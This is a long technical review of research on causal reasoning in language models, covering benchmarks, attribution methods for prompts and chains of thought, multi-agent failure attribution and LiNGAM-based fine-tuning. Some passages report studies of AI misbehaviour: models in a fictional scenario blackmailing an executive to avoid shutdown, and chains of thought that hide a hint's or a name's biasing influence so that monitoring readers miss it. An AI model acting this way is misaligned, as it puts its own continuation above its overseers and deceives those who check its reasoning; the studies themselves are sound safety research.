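A written explanation does not show that the model calculated correlation coefficients internally. The model may have learned that analyses of data usually begin with a remark about correlation, and produced one without comparing any numbers. An intervention would be better evidence, such as changing the numbers to alter a correlation while keeping the causal direction the same, then seeing whether the answer changes.

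Models make a similar mistake with stories. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found that models often infer causes from the order in which events are mentioned, or rely on what they already know about the events instead of the story. Order is a more reasonable clue in a story than in a table, since causes come before their effects, but a narrator can mention the effect first.

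### Remembered answers

A model may get a high knowledge score because it knows, for example, that parents' heights affect their children's, or because it saw the Galton dataset and its accepted graph during training. Either would let it answer correctly from the names alone, but only general knowledge would help much with a new dataset. The attribution scores do not distinguish between the two. Researchers have used several of these datasets for years, so memorisation is a real risk. But GPT-4 Turbo found only 57% of the Sachs relations from the names, so it had not memorised that whole graph.

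One way to reduce the risk is to write questions about events that happened after a model's training data ended. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with a benchmark called CausalProbe 2024. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024 into questions about causes and effects, then tested four models whose training data ended before the articles were published. The table compares the results with those on two older benchmarks, COPA and e-CARE.

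| | COPA | e-CARE | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Chi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the material being new. They conclude that models can retrieve causal knowledge from training but cannot deduce new causal relations. The results don't establish this, because the new questions may also be harder, and the comparison with older benchmarks doesn't control for difficulty. Difficulty clearly affects the scores. The easy and hard versions come from the same articles, so they are equally new, yet every model scored five to seven points lower on the hard one, which includes deliberately misleading cause-and-effect pairs.

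Their statistical check of newness also seems backwards. They measured how predictable each benchmark's text was to the two LLaMA models and treated more predictable text as newer, but text is usually easier for a model to predict if it was in the training data. The publication dates are much better evidence that these models had not seen the articles.

### The "causal parrots" argument

Zečević, Willig, Dhami and Kersting gave the sceptical view its best-known name in *Causal Parrots* (2023). Their argument is roughly this:

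1. Training text contains many statements of causal facts, such as "smoking causes cancer", which people worked out from experiments and observation.
2. A model learns to predict this text, and to do that it only has to learn which statements and words tend to go together.
3. The model can then answer a causal question by repeating what it has learned, without working out the answer from data or a causal model.
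4. So when the answer is in the training text, getting it right is not evidence of causal reasoning.

The reversal experiment fits this argument well, because a model that repeats learned facts would give the same answers whatever the numbers implied. But the answers would also stay the same if the model reasonably discounted the table because it looked strange.

One reply is that repeated knowledge is still knowledge. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), the patterns in scientific writing follow real causal structure because the writers understood that structure. Most people know that smoking causes cancer only because someone told them, and we usually still count this as knowledge. Likewise, a model that only repeats what it has read can be a good source on settled questions. This reply doesn't refute the argument's conclusion, though, because it defends the models'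 answers and not their reasoning.

A more ambitious reply is that predicting text requires learning more than which words go together. In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) compares training to finding out which switch controls which light by flipping one switch at a time. Training text contains huge numbers of passages that differ in small ways, along with the words that follow. In a sentence about translating "dog" into German, for example, the next word is "Hund". Changing either "dog" or "German" changes the word that should follow, while many other changes do not. Pietsch argues that models learn which words make a difference during training, by the same basic logic as an experiment.

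This is a plausible account of how a model could learn more than which words occur together, but a less convincing one of how it could discover causes in the world. Someone testing light switches chooses which one to flip, but nobody sets the conditions described in training text in this way. In the earlier drug example, patients who took the drug survived more often, although the drug was harmful on average. A model could be trained on any number of varied reports of those survival rates and still learn that the drug helps, unless some reports described an experiment or recorded which patients had natural resistance. Pietsch's account depends mostly on his requirement that other relevant circumstances stay the same and his condition that the learned structure represents the world only if the training text is well chosen.

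There is also some experimental evidence that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn the patterns on which causal discovery depends. In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) used artificial sequences generated by mixtures of Markov chains, processes in which each step depends only on the one before. The transformers learned which parts of a sequence stop being informative about each other once another part is known. They ranked the possibilities correctly but did not match the exact probabilities. This is evidence that transformers can learn such patterns from suitable sequences, but it doesn't establish whether a language model uses that ability when it reads a table of blood tests.

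Finally, the contrast between models and people may give people too much credit. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, question the assumption that human reasoning rests on abstract principles and so avoids errors that depend on a problem's content. They compare people and models on everyday reasoning and describe mechanisms that the two share. If they are right, a model's dependence on familiar names is a weakness but doesn't prove that the model isn't reasoning.

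### Questions that supply the necessary facts

A fairer test of reasoning gives the model all the information it needs and removes only the familiar names. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) does this with CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions generated from structural causal models. Each question states the relevant probabilities, so replacing "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂ should not change the answer. *Caliper* also removes the nouns from CRASS and e-CARE, two benchmarks of everyday reasoning.

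They tested nine large models from 2024 to 2026, including Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, and required all nine to answer immediately without writing out any reasoning. They separately tested DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering. The first three columns give averages for the nine models, in per cent and percentage points.

| | With names | With placeholders | Drop | Drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
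|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, questions about interventions | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| CRASS | 91.6 | 62.0 | 29.6 | 15.7 |
| e-CARE | 81.1 | 63.0 | 18.1 | 15.1 |

The CLadder result is the most useful of the three. The large drops on CRASS and e-CARE are hard to interpret because replacing the nouns removes information needed to answer the questions. For example, what happens when a child touches X₁ depends on whether X₁ is a stove or a pillow.

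Even on CLadder, the replacement sometimes damaged the question. In Yu and Zhou's first example, the original question is whether taking a drug increases the chance of freckles. The new version replaces freckles with X₃, but its question is about X₂, which stands for something else. In another example, the question is whether "X₂ coffee" increases the chance of an alarm ringing. Faults like these probably caused some of the 6.7-point drop.

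Yu and Zhou also report that five smaller models' scores did not fall on CLadder's questions about association, and argue that this rules out a general increase in difficulty. But those models scored only about 51% with the original names, and guessing would score 50%, so greater difficulty could hardly have lowered their scores.

Familiar names probably help models answer causal questions even when the prompt contains the necessary numbers. How much they help depends on how the model gets to answer. When placeholders replaced the names, DeepSeek-R1's score dropped about half as much as the average on CLadder and CRASS, although about 20% of its outputs were invalid. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the smaller models, scored 64.0% on the original intervention questions. After seeing five example questions with answers, it scored 72.2% on the versions with placeholders. Testing models on immediate one-word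 answers can therefore underestimate what they can do without familiar names.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

A model can also know a rule about evidence but fail to apply it when making an inference. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested six models on short descriptions of clinical results. One of its tasks, called "causal attribution", is to judge whether a result supports a causal claim. This differs from causal attribution in the sense of explaining a model's output by intervening on the model.

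In one example, 8 of 20 wounds had healed 14 days after treatment with silver sulfadiazine, and the model had to decide whether this showed that the drug speeds up healing. It didn't, because there was no untreated group for comparison. A separate question tested whether the model knew this rule by asking whether the result proved nothing without a comparison group.

There were ten examples per task, and each model answered each example ten times, both directly and with step-by-step reasoning. Five of the six models scored at least 0.95 on the knowledge checks. On the main task, Jullien and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.49, though the twelve figures they list average 0.46:

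| | Main task, direct | Main task, step by step | Knowledge check, direct | Knowledge check, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| o3 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The size of this gap is doubtful because the correct answer to the main task is unclear. The template for the examples gives "contradiction" as the correct label, which the researchers define to mean that the result and the claim cannot both be true. But a drug could speed up healing even if one study failed to show it, so the label should be "neutral". Jullien and colleagues also call "neutral" correct in their discussion of the silver sulfadiazine example. If they scored answers against the template, they marked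 some sound reasoning as wrong.

The answers are better evidence of a problem. Given the same description of the wounds, one response said that nothing followed without a control group, while another said that 40% healing supported the claim. The second is wrong under any labelling. The knowledge check was also much easier than the main task, because it mentioned the missing comparison group, which the model had to identify without a prompt in the main task. Students who can recite that correlation isn't causation also make this mistake when nobody reminds them.

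Averages also hide differences between models. Zhao and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen models often refuse to infer a cause even when the text contains enough evidence, while GPT models tend to infer causes too often. A method that corrects one of these faults could easily make the other worse.

None of these experiments let a model run code, which matters a great deal for the task that Cai and colleagues set. A model that can run a LiNGAM program doesn't have to do the regressions itself, and the program was right on every simulated pair. The model would still have to judge when LiNGAM's assumptions hold and what to do when the output contradicts the variable names. Repeating the reversal experiment with a current model and a code interpreter would test those judgements, especially on Galton, where the numbers alone are enough to recover the graph.

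## Attributing an answer to words, passages and reasoning steps

Cai and colleagues removed either all the meaningful names or all the numbers at once, so their scores can't show which name a model relied on or which rows of numbers misled it. Finding that out requires intervening in the same way on smaller parts, such as single words, sentences, or steps in the model's own reasoning, and the main obstacle is the number of parts.

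### Removing words and passages

If a prompt has n parts and each can be present or absent, the prompt has 2ⁿ versions. Testing every version takes four runs of the model for two parts, 1,024 for ten sentences, and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences.

The simplest shortcut is leave-one-out, which removes each part in turn and needs only n runs besides the original, but it can miss redundant parts. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds of the model's answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 4 if at least one sentence is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing either sentence alone leaves the log-odds at 4, so both get a score of zero.

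Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences instead. For each version of the prompt, they calculate the log-odds that the model would produce its original response, then fit a linear model:

log-odds of the response ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. This works well when responses depend on only a few sentences, as most did in the tests. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Finding the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer took 32 runs.

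The linear model only partly solves the redundancy problem. When fitted to all four versions of the example above, it gives each of the two sentences a weight of 2, which is better than zero. But it predicts log-odds of 5 with both sentences, 3 with only one and 1 with neither, while the true values are 4, 4 and 0. A sum of separate effects cannot represent a case where either sentence alone is enough.

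*SPEX* (2025) and *ProxySPEX* (2025) add terms for combinations of parts. If only a few combinations matter, the number of runs SPEX needs grows with the logarithm of n, but it can still be large. One comparison in *ProxySPEX* used 8n log₂(n) runs, or about 5,200 for 98 sentences. With that many runs, ProxySPEX found significantly more influential parts than LASSO did, while SPEX beat LASSO on only one task.

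*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out. Its algorithm slightly fades random combinations of parts of the prompt and uses the model's derivatives to extrapolate to full removal. Estimating every leave-one-out value to within about ε takes a number of evaluations proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, regardless of prompt length. This guarantee requires stability, meaning that the higher-order terms of the extrapolation shrink quickly. Each evaluation also takes more compute than an ordinary run because it includes derivatives, and the experiments used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Even exact leave-one-out values would miss the two redundant sentences.

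These scores point to whatever led the model to make a statement, which may not support the statement as a cited source would. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, removing that sentence would make the false statement less likely, even though no source supports it. Similarly, a passage reporting a correlation may well be why the model claimed that one thing causes another, even though the passage doesn't support that claim.

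### Attributing each reasoning step to earlier ones

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their final answer, and each step becomes input for the steps after it. A step is therefore both something to explain and a possible cause of what follows. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., ICML workshop, 2026) measures these effects with a method called AttriCoT.

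They first divide the text into units. In a maths problem, each sentence of the question is an input unit, and in a multiple-choice problem each line is. They split the chain of thought and the final answer at blank lines to get the output units. If a chain has more than 100 steps, they merge neighbouring ones. This gives S input units, x₁ to x_S, and T output units, y₁ to y_T.

They then build a structural causal model with one equation for each output unit:

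Lₜ = Σₛ αₛₜ I(xₛ) + Σ_τ β_τₜ I(y_τ) + γₜ + uₜ

Lₜ is the average log-probability of the tokens in unit t, given the text before it. I(·) is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing, γₜ is a constant and uₜ is noise. The second sum covers only the output units before t because a model generates text from left to right.

The importance parameters are α for input units and β for output units. If β between steps 2 and 3 is 0.4, including step 2 in the text multiplies the typical probability of each token in step 3 by e^0.4, or about 1.5. A negative value means the earlier step made the later one less likely.

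Wei and colleagues estimate these parameters by deleting one unit at a time and running the remaining text through the model in a single forward pass. The pass calculates the probability of every token in the existing text without generating new text, so it measures the effect of one deletion on all later units. A question with 5 units and an output with 20 takes 26 passes, including one for the full text, and yields 290 scores. The number of passes grows linearly with the number of units, while the number of scores grows quadratically.

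The last step is a linear regression, but with one deletion at a time it has very little to do. Each equation has as many unknowns as distinct measurements, and Wei and colleagues used no regularisation in their experiments, so the solution is a subtraction:

β_τₜ = Lₜ(full text) − Lₜ(text without y_τ)

The default version of AttriCoT is therefore leave-one-out applied to every pair of units. The assumption that effects add up matters only when the method deletes several units together. AttriCoT-2x adds an equal number of random pairs of deletions, which doubles the computation but improved results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by less than 1%.

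Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on five datasets and four models with 8 or 14 billion weights. They compared it with other methods, including a masking method from *Thought Anchors* (2025) and asking a language model to rank the units by importance. The masking method also deletes one sentence at a time, but it measures how much the model's whole distribution over possible tokens changes. For each method, they removed the units it ranked highest, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measured how far the log-probability of the later unit fell. These are the areas under the resulting curves on GSM8K, where higher is better. "DS" marks models that learned from the reasoning of a DeepSeek model.

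| | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Masking (better version) | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking a model (best result) | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |

AttriCoT scored 3–19% higher than the better version of masking. But on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, their scores were within 4% of each other, and masking scored very slightly higher for one model.

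The test favours AttriCoT because it scores methods by the drop in log-probability, which AttriCoT also uses to rank units. When only one unit is removed, no method can beat leave-one-out by this measure. AttriCoT's narrow lead over masking is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method. Both methods beat the models' own rankings by a much larger margin, which is good evidence that these models are poor at identifying which steps mattered.

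The scores also suggest that a step's influence falls steeply over the next few steps and then levels off. The question matters most at the start, less as the model builds on its own reasoning, and more again about 50–80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the model has usually reached an answer by then and is checking it against the question, but they haven't tested this.

### Deleting a step or writing it again

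AttriCoT leaves the later text unchanged, even if it no longer follows from what remains. Resampling keeps only the text before a step, and the model writes a new step and continues to an answer. The investigator repeats this many times to see how often the answer changes.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose a model has to work out the cost of 12 pens at three for £2, and writes:

1. I'll count the groups of three and multiply by the price of a group.
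2. Twelve pens make 4 groups.
3. 4 × £2 = £8.

If we delete step 2, step 3 uses a 4 that no earlier step has computed. The typical probability of a token in step 3 might fall from 0.9 to 0.6, which gives step 2 a score of ln(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41. But if we resample from step 2, the model will probably write that 12 ÷ 3 = 4 and reach £8 again. Step 2 therefore looks important when we delete it but irrelevant when we resample from it.

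Conversely, deleting step 1 may hardly affect steps 2 and 3, because the question already contains what they need. But when the model rewrites step 1, it may sometimes find the price of a single pen, round it to 67p and answer £8.04.

Deletion better explains why the model wrote a particular sentence. Resampling is more useful for changing the model's conclusions, because it identifies the points where a different choice leads to a different answer. Using resampling, *Thought Anchors* found that sentences that make plans or deal with uncertainty affected the answer more than those that calculate or recall facts, much as in the example.

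Resampling can also underestimate how much the model needs an idea, because the model keeps restoring it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample again whenever a removed idea reappears, and they define the idea's resilience as the number of attempts needed to get rid of it. They measure the idea's effect using only the runs in which it never returned. In the pen example, these would be the runs where the model never works out that there are four groups. Such runs may be unusual in other ways too, so the missing idea may not explain all of the measured effect.

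They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI system can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. For each of four models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. Sentences about self-preservation took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them changed the distribution of outcomes very little, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001–0.003 (zero means the distributions are identical). Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had larger effects, which is partly to be expected because a plan to send a threatening email already includes most of the decision to send it.

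The researchers also tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Experiments that insert handwritten text may therefore underestimate how much a model's reasoning affects its decisions.

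Resampling takes a lot of compute. With 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 50 sentences requires generating 5,000 texts, while AttriCoT would need about 50 forward passes and no new text.

### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

A model's explanation of its answer is a claim about causes, and interventions can test it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates with different strengths was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else unchanged, the model chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, traits and skills, but never gender.

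Matton and colleagues define a concept's causal effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers after and before the change, averaged over the alternative values of the concept. For gender in this example, it is:

0.70 ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

They compare this with the share of explanations that cite the concept as an influence, which is zero for gender. A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between these two quantities across all the question's concepts.

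To do this at scale, they have a second language model list the concepts and rewrite the questions. They assume that this model can change one concept without affecting the others, which is sometimes doubtful. For example, making a candidate 22 years old also changes how much experience a reader will expect. Correlation also ignores how often the explanations mention the concepts overall. A model that mentioned gender in 2% of its explanations and each other concept in 1% could get a high score while almost always leaving out its main reason.

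They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the explanations hid the influence of both bias and the models' safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence affected the answer.

A simpler test inserts a single word into the question and checks whether the model's explanation mentions the word when it affects the answer. In one example from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), adding "exultantly" changed a model's answer, and the explanation mentioned the word. In another, adding "grayish" had a large effect, but the explanation didn't mention it. The test also measures how often explanations mention insertions that made no difference, because otherwise a model could pass by repeating every word of the question.

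An explanation can leave out the main influence on an answer and still affect the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of the chain into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and had the model finish each version 100 times.

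The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices, so the dishonesty was not confined to a single sentence. For example, the models used the word "Wait" 30% less often with a hint, which suggests that they reconsidered less. Someone who reads a chain of thought to check whether a model is being honest could easily miss this kind of bias.

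Macar and colleagues found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in the name. They compared names suggesting a Black woman with names suggesting a white man, and a regression attributed 77.5% of the difference in decisions to the kinds of sentences in the model's reasoning. The regression was observational, though, and statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

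### Finding the step that made a group of agents fail

Many AI systems now consist of several agents, which are language models that take turns planning, searching the web or writing code. When such a system fails, developers want to know which step to fix. Researchers call the search for this step failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

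Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a model to find it. They created the training data in two ways:

- They took failed runs and had DeepSeek-R1, which knew the right answer, propose a correction for each step in turn. After each correction they reran the rest of the task. The first step whose correction led to success became the decisive error.
- They took successful runs, corrupted one step and continued from there. If the run then failed, the corrupted step was the decisive error.

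This gave them more than 2,000 labelled runs, which they used to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward was for naming the right agent and half for naming the right step, with partial credit of 0.61 for being one step off and 0.14 for two steps off.

The labels come from real interventions, but chance can distort them. If a system had a 20% chance of succeeding on any rerun, even when the correction was irrelevant, one of the first five steps would be blamed 67% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses this by resampling a step and comparing the distributions of outcomes, though the method has so far been validated only on synthetic examples.

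*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses existing models without further training. A language model lists suspicious steps in the log, builds a graph of which steps depended on which, and picks a step that probably caused the failure. A second stage searches the neighbouring steps in the graph. It predicts the final answer the run would have given with the first i steps corrected, and measures how much closer that answer is to the right one than the answer predicted with only i − 1 steps corrected.

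In one example, a web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions for a programming puzzle at step 8, and another agent passed them on at step 9. At step 12, a third agent made up a solution. DCFA attributed the failure to step 12 because correcting that step appeared to help most. However, a language model only estimated the effect of the correction, and nothing was rerun. The measure of closeness is also questionable because it compares the meanings of the two answers. The right answer to this puzzle was a single punctuation mark and the system had answered "k", so a partial improvement makes little sense.

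Both groups used Who&When, a benchmark introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The table gives the percentage of decisive steps each method found when also given the correct answer to the task.

| | 126 automatically built systems | 58 handcrafted systems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| AgenTracer-8B | 42.9 | 20.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.7 | 17.2 |
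| DCFA, average of six models | 44.8 | 20.7 |
| DCFA with DeepSeek-R1 | 53.2 | 22.4 |

Training clearly helped Qwen3-8B, but the other differences on the handcrafted systems are small. AgenTracer-8B found 12 of the 58 errors, Claude Sonnet 4 found 10 and DCFA with DeepSeek-R1 found 13. Logs from the handcrafted systems average about 52 steps, compared with nine for the automatically built systems, and models have trouble finding one detail in a long text. Zhao and colleagues add that such benchmarks mostly use simple tasks, while real software work can involve changing many files.

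Even a rerun can mislead if it doesn't restore the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and repeated the same actions. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 reruns differed from the original, and when they failed 20% of the time, 20 did. The saved states didn't include the random number generator's position in its sequence, and restoring it made every rerun match. The final results were the same in all cases, so it is unclear how often this problem would lead someone to blame the wrong step.

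Failure attribution identifies the step where an agent made up a solution in the puzzle example, but it doesn't explain why the model did so. The cause might have been the missing definitions, an instruction to always give an answer, or a habit learned in training. To find out, an investigator would have to change the agent's input or internal activations at step 12 and see whether it still made up a solution. AgenTracer-8B was trained on labels produced by interventions, but when given a new log, it only predicts which step an intervention would identify, without running one.

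## Turning a diagnosis into training examples

AgenTracer's training labels came from rerunning failed tasks with one step changed. Cai and colleagues had found that several models misuse numbers, so they wrote training examples in which the right answer follows from a statistical analysis.

They gave the model the results of the analysis rather than the numbers themselves. Each example contains the names and definitions of two variables, the results of two checks from LiNGAM, an explanation of what the results mean, and the correct answer. They trained Mistral-7B, which was not one of the five models whose attribution scores they had measured, so they were assuming it shared the others' weakness.

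### How LiNGAM finds a direction

LiNGAM infers the direction of cause and effect from the noise, because correlation alone isn't enough to determine it. Suppose X causes Y through the equation Y = bX + U, where U is everything else that affects Y. If no hidden variable affects both X and Y, U is independent of X, meaning knowing X gives no information about U.

LiNGAM fits a regression in each direction and examines the residuals. Regressing the effect on the cause X leaves the noise U as the residual, which is independent of X. In the reverse regression, the residual and the predictor are both mixtures of X and U, so they usually depend on each other.

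For example, let X and U be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X + U. There are four equally likely cases:

| X | U | Y | Residual when X predicts Y | Residual when Y predicts X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1 and a residual of Y − X = U. This residual is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever value X takes, so it is independent of X.

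Regressing X on Y gives a slope of ½, because the covariance of X and Y is 1 and the variance of Y is 2. The residual is X − Y/2 = (X − U)/2, which is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0. The size of the residual therefore depends on Y, so this direction fails the check and LiNGAM identifies X as the cause.

Yet the second residual has no correlation with Y. In every row of the table one of the two is zero, so their product is zero too. The same thing happens with any data, because least squares sets the slope a to cov(X, Y) / var(Y):

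cov(Y, X − aY) = cov(X, Y) − a var(Y) = 0

Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, goes through this calculation and concludes that a test of correlation cannot implement LiNGAM.

In their training examples, as in their earlier LiNGAM instructions, Cai and colleagues ask whether the residual is "correlated" with the predictor. They may have meant "dependent", and correlations between transformed variables can detect some kinds of dependence. In the example, the square of Y and the square of the residual have a correlation of −1. But the transformation has to suit the data. *A direct method for estimating a causal ordering* (2014) suggests functions such as tanh, and here the tanh of the residual has no correlation with Y, again because one of the two is zero in every case.

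*DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) extends the method to any number of variables. It finds a variable that is independent of the residuals left after using it to predict each of the others, and places that variable first in the causal order. It then subtracts the variable's effect from the rest and repeats the search on what remains.

The subtraction matters because checking pairs in isolation can fail. One of their examples, with the variables renamed, is:

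- A = e₁
- B = 1.5A + e₂
- C = 0.8B − 1.5A + e₃

The noise terms e₁, e₂ and e₃ are independent and non-Gaussian. B causes C, but A affects both, so neither regression between B and C leaves an independent residual. DirectLiNGAM first identifies A and subtracts its effect, which leaves e₂ from B and 0.8e₂ + e₃ from C. A second round then puts B before C. Cai and colleagues' training examples contain only two variables, so they don't teach this step.

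### When both directions pass

The method needs non-Gaussian noise because of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. In the earlier example, Y and the second residual both contain X and U, which are not Gaussian, so Y and that residual had to be dependent.

Now suppose that X and U follow standard normal distributions and Y is still X + U. The residual (X − U)/2 is again uncorrelated with Y, but now it is also independent of Y because the two are jointly Gaussian. X still causes Y, and their correlation is 0.71, but both directions pass the check, so we cannot determine the direction from the residuals, however much data we collect.

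Other assumptions can sometimes identify the causal direction. Ni describes a method for Gaussian data that assumes equal noise variances. In this example the variance of X is 1 and the variance of Y is 2, so the method would correctly choose X as the cause. But whether this assumption holds depends on the units of measurement. Dividing Y by 10 would make its variance 0.02, and the method would then choose Y.

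### Four scenarios for each pair

Each of the two checks can pass or fail, which gives four scenarios. Cai and colleagues assign an answer to each:

| Scenario | Residual correlated with X when X predicts Y? | Residual correlated with Y when Y predicts X? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Undefined by the data, so use knowledge of the variables |
| 2 | No | No | No causal relation |
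| 3 | No | Yes | X causes Y |
| 4 | Yes | No | Y causes X |

If we read "correlated" as "dependent", the answers in scenarios 3 and 4 match LiNGAM's. The answer in scenario 1 is also sensible. Both checks can fail because of a hidden common cause, measurement error or a curved relationship, and LiNGAM then has no basis for choosing a direction.

The answer in scenario 2 can be wrong. Both checks pass for the Gaussian pair above, although X causes Y. They can also pass because there are too few observations to detect the dependence, and Ni warns that nearly Gaussian noise makes this more likely. Adding a third check for whether X and Y themselves are related would catch many of these cases. If they are, the direction is unknown, and the model should use its knowledge of the variables as it does in scenario 1.

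Cai and colleagues collected 300 causal pairs and wrote one example of each scenario for every pair, which gave them 1,200 training examples. Another 106 pairs, including harder ones from the Sachs data on immune cells, gave them 424 test examples.

Using every pair in all four scenarios is a clever way to discourage a model from relying on names. With a father's height and his child's, for instance, the right answer is that the father's height causes the child's in one example, that the child's causes the father's in another, and that there is no causal relation in a third. The names are the same each time, so a model can't get all three right without using the reported results. Cai and colleagues also randomised the order in which the prompts introduced the variables.

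They describe the reported results as the output of LiNGAM, but a single dataset for a pair produces only one of the four outcomes. The other three must have come from simulated data or from results written to fit the scenario. A literal correlation test on least-squares residuals can't have produced them, because it would have put every example in scenario 2.

The model never sees the underlying data, so the source of the results makes little difference to what it learns. The source does affect what "accuracy" means. In scenarios 2 to 4, an answer is correct if it agrees with the reported results, even if the answer is that a child's height causes the father's height. Three quarters of the test therefore measures whether answers follow a stated rule, rather than whether they are true.

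### Accuracy before and after training

The training was a single pass through the 1,200 examples on one rented Amazon server, using the small LoRA update described earlier. Cai and colleagues compared the result with six models that had no extra training but received the same instructions:

| | Scenario 1: use knowledge | Scenario 2: no relation | Scenario 3: X causes Y | Scenario 4: Y causes X | Overall |
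|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Claude 2 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.90, above GPT-4 Turbo's 0.82. About 40% of the gain came from scenario 4 and 35% from scenario 1.

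GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did far worse in scenario 4 than in scenario 3, although the two tasks are mirror images. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the counterintuitive results reported in scenario 4, saying the models relied on their own knowledge instead. The attribution scores had shown the same reliance on names, and fine-tuning removed it completely from Mistral-7B's answers on this test.

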